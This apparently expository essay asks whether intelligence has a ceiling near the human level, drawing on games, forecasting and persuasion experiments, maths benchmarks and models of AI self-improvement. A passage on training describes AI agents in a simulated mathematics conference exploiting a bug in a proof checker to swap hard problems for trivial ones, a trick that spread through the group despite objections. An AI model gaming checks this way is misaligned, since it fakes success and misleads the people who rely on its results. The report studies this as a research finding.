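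An intelligent system also faces more ordinary limits of time and materials. Organisms and economies are too complicated to simulate precisely, so anyone who wants to know how they will respond has to wait and see. Building things also takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to build.

Missing information is another limit. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time on average, so people are already at the ceiling for that task. In chaotic systems such as the weather, tiny measurement errors grow until they spoil the forecast. A more intelligent forecaster might choose better measurements, but could not use information that no instrument had recorded.

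Some problems become harder so quickly that extra computation hardly helps. Suppose that the only way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination, and that each extra piece doubles the number of combinations. Increasing computation by 12 orders of magnitude, or about 2^40 times, would let a machine handle only 40 more pieces, so the returns really are logarithmic in this case. But such limits usually describe the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation. For example, a delivery company can use a route that is nearly as short as the shortest one.

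Logic also rules some things out, such as a program that can always determine whether any other program will eventually stop. The mathematician Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, in which case brains might escape some of the limits on digital machines. But this would not put a ceiling on every possible design, because engineers who understood that physics might be able to build a device that used it.

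## Testing for ceilings in games, forecasting, persuasion and mathematics

If the best humans were close to the highest possible intelligence, they should also be close to perfect at many of the tasks that require intelligence. We can check this for a given task by comparing the best human and the best machine with the task ceiling, which is the best possible performance. The ceiling is usually unknown, but it can't be lower than what the best machine already achieves. So if a machine far outperforms every human, people were far from the ceiling for that task. We learn much less if the machine matches the best humans and then stops improving, because the limit could come from either the task or the machine's method.

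No single task can show whether general intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level. Pocket calculators have been far better than people at arithmetic for about fifty years, but nobody thinks they refute such a ceiling. Tasks that need judgement are more informative, and researchers long treated board games as the best examples.

### Four games

Draughts, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, has a known ceiling. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta, who had started work in 1989, published a proof that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program, Chinook, cannot lose from the usual starting position.

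The best human checkers player came close to perfect play. Marion Tinsley, who dominated the game from the 1950s to the 1990s, lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. In a 1992 match against an earlier version of Chinook, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. So a task can have a ceiling near the human level even if it takes years to master.

In chess, people turned out to be much further from the ceiling. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many points in games between them. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, while the best programs are rated above 3,600 on lists of computer players. If the two scales matched, a program would score about 60 times as many points as Carlsen. They may not match, because programs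 earn those ratings by playing one another.

Handicaps avoid this problem. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that when machines first overtook people at chess, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the humans back in front. The machines can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Alexander estimates that a three-pawn handicap is about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so there was more room above the champion than between the two.

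Chess results from the normal starting position hide most of this room for improvement. Strong programs draw with each other so often that organisers of computer tournaments make them start from unbalanced positions. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, a grandmaster who draws against a perfect opponent has achieved the best possible result, despite playing many moves that a program would improve.

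Before machines could measure it, Go players tried to guess how far they were from perfect play. A common guess was that a top professional would need three or four handicap stones (extra stones placed on the board before play begins) to have an even game against a perfect player. The Japanese champion Fujisawa Shuko was more pessimistic, and is said to have guessed that if a god of Go knew 100 things about the game, he himself knew about six.

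DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in 2016. The next year DeepMind reported that a new version had won 100 games to nil against the version that played Lee. In January 2018 Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, started with a two-stone advantage against Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, and still lost. Games against machines can show that the professionals' guess of three or four stones wasn't much too high, but not whether it was about right or too low.

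The best Go programs aren't perfect either. Researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which is far stronger than any professional. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by creating large encircled groups that KataGo misjudged. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. It is therefore possible to play Go better than the best machines do, at least against opponents who know their weaknesses.

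In heads-up limit poker, a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, even a perfect player loses many hands through bad luck. Bowling and colleagues at Alberta announced in 2015 that they had essentially solved it. No opponent, however clever, could win more than about 0.001 big blinds a hand from their strategy on average (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Luck typically moves a player's result by about 5 big blinds a hand. Someone who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands, and the uncertainty in their average would still be

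5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.0006 big blinds a hand.

A lifetime of play would barely be enough to tell this strategy from a perfect one. Nobody has measured as precisely how far a professional is from the ceiling. In 2008 an earlier and weaker Alberta program narrowly beat a team of professionals, winning three matches, losing two and drawing one.

| Game | Task ceiling | Best machine | Best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
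| Draughts | A draw against perfect play | At the ceiling | A handful of losses in a career |
| Chess | Unknown, probably a draw | Can give up 2.4 pawns | At least 2.4 pawns short |
| Go | Unknown | Beat the top-ranked player from two stones behind | More than two stones short |
| Heads-up limit poker | Known to about 0.001 big blinds a hand | Practically at the ceiling | Distance not known |

Human champions played draughts almost perfectly but were far from perfect at chess and Go, which are more complex games. But real life is less orderly than a board game, and according to one prominent argument, people are near the ceiling at most of what matters in real life.

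### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted near-human ceilings on many tasks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They thought people were limited mainly by speed, which most work doesn't require. In many other areas they expected a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and they thought people were already near that limit.

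They named two such areas, forecasting and persuasion. They predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially if aided by simple automated tools, at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite argue for a near-human ceiling on intelligence. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they deny that intelligence is a useful scale for comparing people with machines. But if most important tasks had ceilings just above trained humans, a much more intelligent system would gain little from its intelligence, and a near-human ceiling would hold in practice. They also admit that their predictions need sharpening, since it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor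 human weaknesses such as poor calibration in forecasters or impatience in persuaders.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

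The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the policies and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. All the persuaders except the members of the public could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
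|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated AI's lead after coaching within the coached debaters' own experiment, where the lead before coaching had been 6.0 points. The improvement in the debaters' own scores was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI average. The best shifted opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

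The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from quantity. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters held the AI systems to similar lengths and delays, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across humans and machines, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

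This result is awkward for both sides. Word for word, the AI systems were no more persuasive than well-coached people, so the experiment gives no evidence that they better understand how to change minds. But the systems still outperformed people, and speed seems to have made nearly all the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor expected speed to be irrelevant in most areas, yet it appears to have been decisive in one of the two areas they chose.

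The fourth experiment put a small amount of participants' own money at stake. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this kind of evidence when they discussed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily, so such a test doesn't show that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. The same objection applies to a £1 bonus. The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting, to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. They might have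 narrowed the gap if they could have pasted in prepared paragraphs, which are the sort of simple tool the prediction allows.

So the experiments refute the broad claim that trained people are near the ceiling of persuasion in text, but they leave the narrower claim about self-interest mostly untested. They also don't show where the ceiling is. AI persuaded 48% of the participants who initially opposed the policy to support it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders, and nobody knows whether a better persuader could have won over the rest.

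Lasting persuasion is harder for both AI and humans. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the effect on donations was no longer detectable. The human persuaders were strangers and communicated only in writing, so a friend or a salesperson in the same room might do better.

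### Chaos and irreducible error

Forecasting fits the idea of a near-human task ceiling better than persuasion does, because some of the future is unpredictable. The standard example is the weather, a chaotic system in which small measurement errors grow. If a forecast starts with a temperature error of 0.1 degrees and the error doubles every two days, it reaches 6.4 degrees after 12 days, and the forecast is of little use. Halving the starting error would extend the useful forecast by only two days, and instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend it by about twenty.

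Better measurement helps less in the real atmosphere. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving of the error added one day to the forecast, and each later halving added half as much as the previous one, better measurement could never add more than two days in total. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) gives about 15 days as the point at which weather forecasts become random.

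A forecaster's score shows how irreducible error limits improvement. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't reduce the first term, and the second is the forecaster's error. If the favourite in a match has a 60% chance of winning, someone who knows this scores 0.24 on average, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% scores 0.25. Perfect knowledge of the odds improves the score by only 0.01. For an event with a 99% chance, the same two forecasters would score about 0.01 and 0.25.

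The true chance of an event depends on what a forecaster could find out. An outsider may do no better than 50% on whether a president will resign tomorrow, but the president already knows. A machine that can read more sources than any person may therefore reduce some of the error that looks irreducible to people.

### How much room is left above the best forecasters?

Daniel Reeves expects AI to become slightly better at forecasting than the best humans, but not much better. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, 2026), he argues that most of the events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. In 2010, he and his colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with simple statistical models for American sports and cinema takings. The markets were only 3–6% more accurate.

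Alexander answers that sports organisers deliberately keep results uncertain. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to make teams equal, because nobody would watch a match with a known result. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 points better than the score from saying 50% every time. On Metaculus, a forecasting website whose questions in this comparison are mostly about geopolitics, the professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. That is a bigger improvement than would be possible if the sports figures applied directly to these questions.

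A forecaster who says 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the Metaculus professionals score about 0.12. How much of that remaining error a better forecaster could remove depends on the true chances of the events. If the true chance on every question were either 14% or 86%, even a forecaster who knew those chances would score 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 0.12 on average, and the professionals would be at the ceiling. If the true chances were 5% or 95%, such a forecaster would average less than 0.05, and the professionals could still remove more than half of their error. The professionals' score is the same in both cases, so we cannot find the task's ceiling from human results alone.

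Alexander tried to estimate the limit by analogy, using what he calls napkin maths. On a scale where the average human scores about 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100, he guessed that the best possible AI would reach 56, 65 or 85. He got the highest figure by assuming that people are as far from the limit in forecasting as they are in chess. If a market gave a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, his three hypothetical AIs would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. He thought there was about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond top humans, but even his most optimistic estimate is far from perfect foresight.

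### Have machines caught up with superforecasters?

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. One study found that they could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with AI systems on dataset questions, which are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and market questions, which come from prediction platforms.

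The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Seventeen entries were also ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions. The institute said the results were more consistent with equality than with an AI lead. It also warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

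Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the answer, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. The objection matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was specifically about teams.

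Good Judgment also suspects that the machines copy the markets. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found that none had reliably beaten the price it was given, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If the best humans and the best machines both only match the market, all three may be near the ceiling, or the humans and machines may be relying on its prices.

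The Metaculus Cup is a live forecasting contest, so it has no fixed human baseline. Entrants predict dozens of events over four months and score more points the earlier their forecasts become accurate and the longer they stay accurate. An AI system won the cup that ended in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

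The humans who enter these tournaments are not necessarily the world's best, and four months is too short to test predictions about the distant future. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a different series of contests, run by Metaculus, AI systems trailed the company's professional forecasters by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. Even these professionals may not be the right standard, since Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says they are not the same as its superforecasters.

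Betting profits are hard to interpret as evidence of forecasting skill because big wins make the news and small losses don't. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Winning sixteen even-money bets in a row, staking everything each time, would be enough to do that, and luck alone would produce such a run about once in 65,000 attempts. The profits may well reflect skill, but so many people bet on Kalshi that luck could also explain them.

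*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified. AI has probably caught up with the best individuals on standard questions, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms a good team with simple tools. It may still be behind on less standard questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialists thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

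Recent progress has been fast, though, so it is risky to bet on this prediction. If systems built in different ways all level off over the next few years at about the same score, just above the best human teams, the most likely reason would be irreducible error. If a machine kept improving beyond that score, it would show that people had mistaken their own limits for the limits of the subject.

Speed and price also matter. A prediction from superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the AI company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes asking its system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040 and getting a probability of 7% in five minutes. Someone with a thousand decisions to make would benefit greatly from such a system even if it were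 no more accurate than a person.

Reeves doubts that forecasting can settle whether intelligence has a ceiling just above the human level. He compares it to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. On this view, a near-human ceiling in forecasting would not be evidence about the limits of intelligence. He expects AI to become far better than people at most things and regards forecasting as an exception.

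### Mathematics and the limits of a test

A mathematical proof is right or wrong, and no random event can change that, so a task ceiling near the human level would need an explanation other than chance.

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test AI systems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best systems.

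These scores show that progress in mathematics had reached the top of the test, not that it had reached a ceiling. A system that could barely solve all 43 problems and one a thousand times better would both score 100%. Mistakes in a test can put the highest achievable score below 100%, because even a perfect mathematician would lose marks wherever the official answer was wrong.

A test with known answers is also limited to problems that people can solve, and someone had to solve each of the 43 problems to mark it. They come from different specialities, and no single mathematician could be expected to solve them all, so a perfect score suggests more breadth than any individual has. But it can't show that a machine has gone beyond what mathematicians collectively know.

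Open problems remove that limit. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of them still unanswered, and in 2026 Epoch made a test from open problems. The best human score on such a test is zero by definition, and any correct solution goes beyond published knowledge. AI systems have begun to produce some correct solutions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* cites AI solutions to important open problems as one reason its author changed his mind about what language models can do.

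Even in mathematics, an open problem may not be one that humans have found hard. In October 2025 staff at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the list, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing ones in the literature. Other problems remain open because hardly anyone has tried them, and a machine that solves one of these may be no better than a competent specialist with a free month. Solving a problem on which leading mathematicians have spent decades would clearly show that a machine can do something they couldn't.

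No one knows the maximum score on a set of open mathematical problems either, because some may have no proof or disproof from the usual axioms, and others may have only proofs too long for any computer to find. Mathematics must have limits of this kind, but nothing we know about them suggests that they lie just above the level of the best human mathematicians.

### How long did machines take to cross the human range?

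If a ceiling lay just above the best humans, machines should improve more slowly as they approached the top of the human range. Yudkowsky draws that range as narrow, with the village idiot almost touching Einstein on a line that starts at a mouse, which seems to imply that a machine would cross the range very quickly.

The record in games looks different. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts found that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best, as Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex. Draughts took about forty years, from the first working program in the early 1950s to Chinook's world title in 1994. In 1997, the best Go program needed an 11-stone handicap to beat an 11-year-old child, and 19 years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

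Human abilities range widely even though human brains are very alike. To explain how this could happen, Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares people to a yard full of rocket cars. The cars share a design, but some go at hundreds of miles an hour while others barely move because they have broken parts. Repairing a broken car might take an afternoon, even though inventing the rocket car took centuries. Similarly, harmful mutations could make people differ widely in ability even if improving on the basic design were very hard. In that case, we couldn't infer from the similarity of human brains how fast an engineer could get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

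Alexander considered several other explanations. People might play chess with brain hardware that evolved for other purposes, like a child who has a powerful computer but can only use it to build a calculator inside the game Minecraft. The worst players would then be using almost none of their brain's capacity and the best would be using much of it. Machines might also be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, which would keep their overall results within the human range for years. Or the human range might be enormous, with Einstein as far from an average person as that person is from a mouse.

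Language models have revived the dispute. Critics say these systems have been between the village idiot and Einstein for years, much longer than the drawing led people to expect. Yudkowsky has conceded that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from one to the other. He also pointed out that it took about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that he hadn't been wrong about the size of the space above Einstein. Defenders of the drawing add that it showed distances between minds and never gave a timetable. Some of them doubt that language models belong on the line, since a huge store of knowledge can make up for weaker reasoning, and training on human writing may separately affect how fast the models improve.

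The criticism is fair about speed, especially since many people once used the drawing to argue that a machine would cross the human range in days or weeks. It doesn't support a near-human ceiling, because chess programs passed the best human players and kept improving for decades. Forecasting systems crossed the human range quickly. On Alexander's rough scale, GPT-4 was at the level of the average human in 2023, and the best systems had roughly caught up with the superforecasters three years later.

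A wide human range isn't strong evidence that intelligence can go higher than Einstein's either, although Hofstadter's version of the drawing seemed to suggest it. If Grace's explanation is right, the best individuals are just those with the fewest broken parts, and repairs stop helping once every part works.

### Which tasks get measured?

All these comparisons come from a biased sample of tasks. As readers of Slate Star Codex pointed out, people organise contests between humans and computers only when both sides have a chance. Nobody holds a match in multiplying ten-digit numbers, where machines won long ago, or in persuading a room full of politicians, where machines couldn't compete until recently. Researchers are also more likely to notice tasks on which machines cross the human range slowly, because there is more time to hold an interesting contest. Published crossing times therefore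 look longer than they would in a random sample of tasks.

The sample of tasks is also biased towards those that leave room to outperform humans. A good benchmark separates strong performers from weak ones, which rules out anything people already do almost perfectly. Healthy adults recognise their mother's face practically every time, so no machine could do much better, but nobody publishes this as an example of a ceiling near human level. Chess and Go became famous partly because they are too deep for anyone to master completely.

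Benchmarks also need quick and clear scoring. A game ends in an hour, and a computer can check a formal proof, but it may take twenty years to find out whether someone ran a ministry or brought up a child well. Machines can practise games and proofs millions of times, while people get far fewer chances to learn from work that takes decades to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that people are near the ceiling in much of this unmeasured work, because luck dominates the outcome. People could also be far from the ceiling, because they get so little feedback on their mistakes, and without a clear score they would have trouble noticing.

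## Asking whether AI trained on human work would stop at the human level

AI could plateau near the human level even if far more intelligent minds are possible, and for the first few years observers would not be able to distinguish that plateau from a ceiling on intelligence.

The principle of mediocrity is a weaker argument against a plateau at the human level than against a ceiling, because today's AI is obviously connected to that level. Developers train it on human writing, pay people to grade its answers, and mostly set it problems that people already know how to solve.

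### Learning to predict human text

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that this doesn't necessarily limit the model to the ability of the people who wrote the text, because predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a writer who starts by choosing two large prime numbers can easily write down their product, followed by the primes. A program given the product has to factor it to predict the rest. Nobody expects language models to factor huge numbers this way, but the example shows that training can reward ability beyond the writer's.

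*Transcendence* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested whether a network trained to imitate people can outperform them. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at a rating of about 1,500 when it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. A network that copied the players exactly would find the best move 40% of the time, but one that always chose the most common move would find it every time, because only 10% of the players make each mistake.

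This works only if people make different mistakes. If half of them make the same mistake, the network will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues also found that a network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, perhaps because those players' games were too alike.

A later paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu and colleagues, 2025), describes two more ways a model can outperform the people it learned from. It can rely on the most knowledgeable source for each question, and it can combine facts that were spread across different sources. Together these could make a system better than any individual at a very wide range of tasks, so imitation alone does not imply a plateau at the level of the best person. But they don't give the model a way to correct an error that everyone makes, or to learn a fact that nobody has written down.

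### When the text runs out

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of new high-quality text later this decade. This shortage could stop progress, but there is no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level. The amount of text depends on how much people have written, and a more efficient training method could learn more from the same amount.

Models can write more text themselves, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Suppose a rare expression occurs in one sentence in a thousand, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none contains the expression, in which case the successor never learns it. Over several generations, rare expressions disappear.

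The result is different if something selects the good attempts. A model that solves a difficult problem only 1% of the time has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. If a computer can check which solutions are correct, developers can train the model on those, and the model will then solve similar problems more often and can move on to harder ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in roughly this way, without any human games. It searched ahead for moves better than its first guesses, then trained on the results to improve those guesses.

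David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will increasingly learn this way, by trial and error with rewards. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

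The method needs problems that are only slightly too hard. If a model solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly all fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Someone therefore has to provide a long series of gradually harder problems, or find a way for the system to produce them.

### Human graders and automatic checks

Developers also train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Silver and Sutton warn that this can limit a system, because it cannot discover a strategy that its graders fail to appreciate. When AlphaGo played move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. If professionals had graded each move during training, they might have taught the program not to play it.

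The limit may be well above what the graders could do, since judging is often easier than doing. Most people can tell that a bridge has stayed up without being able to design one. A system can also outperform its grader if it already has the relevant knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as the older GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 and far better than the weaker model, but not as well as it could when trained on correct answers.

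A computer can judge proofs, games and much computer programming without a human grader. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results that go beyond what people had published, including faster ways to multiply matrices and a proof about the equations of fluid flow. Most of their examples come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can test at least part of the work. There is no such test for a legal strategy or a plan for a school.

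Silver and Sutton propose using measurements from the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, as rewards. This avoids relying on a grader's opinion, but somebody still has to choose the measurements, and many of the results arrive slowly. A system that has to wait five years to find out whether a treatment worked gets only two rounds of feedback in a decade, however fast it thinks and however many trials it runs at once.

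Systems can also learn to cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually boycotted, but they had no power to stop the others. Training on the "successful" proofs would have raised the agents' score without improving their mathematics. Developers can repair a bug once they know about it, but it is harder to notice one in a check of work that no person fully understands.

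### Concepts inherited from people

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, suggests that AI may face an "abstraction barrier". Current systems learn concepts that people have already put into words, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but all of it written before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus.

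They are probably right, but a reader from that time with only a library would have failed too. People needed telescopes, clocks and centuries of experiments. The thought experiment therefore shows that text alone is not enough, but not that a machine with access to instruments could not form new concepts.

Lerchner's own argument is stronger. He holds that computation cannot discover new basic concepts unless a being with experiences connects the symbols to physical reality. If he is right, laboratory equipment would not help a machine without experiences discover such concepts. His argument depends on a disputed claim about consciousness. The strategies that AlphaZero found without studying human games are some evidence against the argument, but not decisive, because people gave AlphaZero the rules and it never had to work out from observation what a piece or a legal move was. The recent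 mathematical results are also inconclusive, since a new proof may only combine old ideas.

A weaker version of the barrier is easier to accept. New scientific concepts have to pass experimental tests, which would slow progress but not stop it at the human level. Genewein and colleagues add that even if the barrier kept each individual system near that level, large groups of systems might still far exceed it.

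### When research gets harder

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that improvements in AI will probably not keep speeding up, partly because good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are the standard example. Chipmakers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad's argument against a runaway intelligence explosion makes a long slowdown more plausible, but it gives no reason for progress to stop at any particular level.

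Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply the extra researchers. It took decades to train 18 times as many people, whereas developers can run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher as soon as they have the computing power. They conservatively estimate that better chips and algorithms together reduce the cost of running a given system at least fourfold a year. At that rate, 18 times as many copies would cost the same as the original number after

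log 18 / log 4 ≈ 2.1 years.

The copies would still have to share computers for their experiments, so 18 times as many researchers would not necessarily produce 18 times as much research. The reply also assumes an AI that is already as good as a human researcher, so it does not apply if progress stalls before that point.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the contest between these two effects. Whether improvements build on one another depends on the ratio

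R = *χa*/*σ*

- *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI research.
- *χ* is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and other bottlenecks on the way to the next system.
- *σ* is the rate at which further progress gets harder.

If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development. If R is below 1, the gains shrink from round to round. Spending more money speeds up research, but in the basic version of the model it does not change R. Exchanging ideas can matter more, because laboratories that would each have an R below 1 alone may have an R above 1 together.

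In one version, Burtsev assumes that a given approach to AI has a capability limit, which he sets at 1. Progress gets harder as capability *x* approaches this limit, with *σ* = 2/(1 − *x*). He puts AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8, only for illustration. The table adds the assumption that *χa* stays at 6 and leaves out the delay between one system and the next, so the speed of progress is proportional to (1 − *x*)²*e*^(6*x*).

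| Capability *x* | Difficulty *σ* | R | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 4 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.67 | 6 | 1 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 (ASI) | 10 | 0.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

The self-amplifying phase ends between AGI and ASI, but progress at the ASI level is still almost five times as fast as at the start. So even if Thorstad is right that acceleration will stop, machines could go well beyond humans before research becomes very slow. With a smaller *χa* they might not. Burtsev presents his scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts, and he warns that the limit of 1 applies to one approach, so a new approach could raise it.

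### Many copies of one system

If the abilities of individual AI systems plateaued, developers could still run more copies. If running costs fall fourfold a year, a budget that pays for one copy today will pay for about 65,000 in eight years. That is roughly the size of the human organisations that Genewein and colleagues use in their definition of superintelligence. The copies could also exchange information much faster than people can. An AI director might be able to talk to every employee each morning, which a human company director can't do, and that would reduce the need for layers of managers.

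But the number of copies is a poor measure of what the group can do. Genewein and colleagues think human organisations gain mainly from working in parallel and from having members with different skills. Copies of one system can work in parallel, but it is an open question how much their skills can differ, even with different instructions.

Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. A majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of one AI system have the same 60% chance but all make the same errors, the vote will be right only 60% of the time. Real copies would fall between these cases, since different instructions and sources of information would make their errors less alike.

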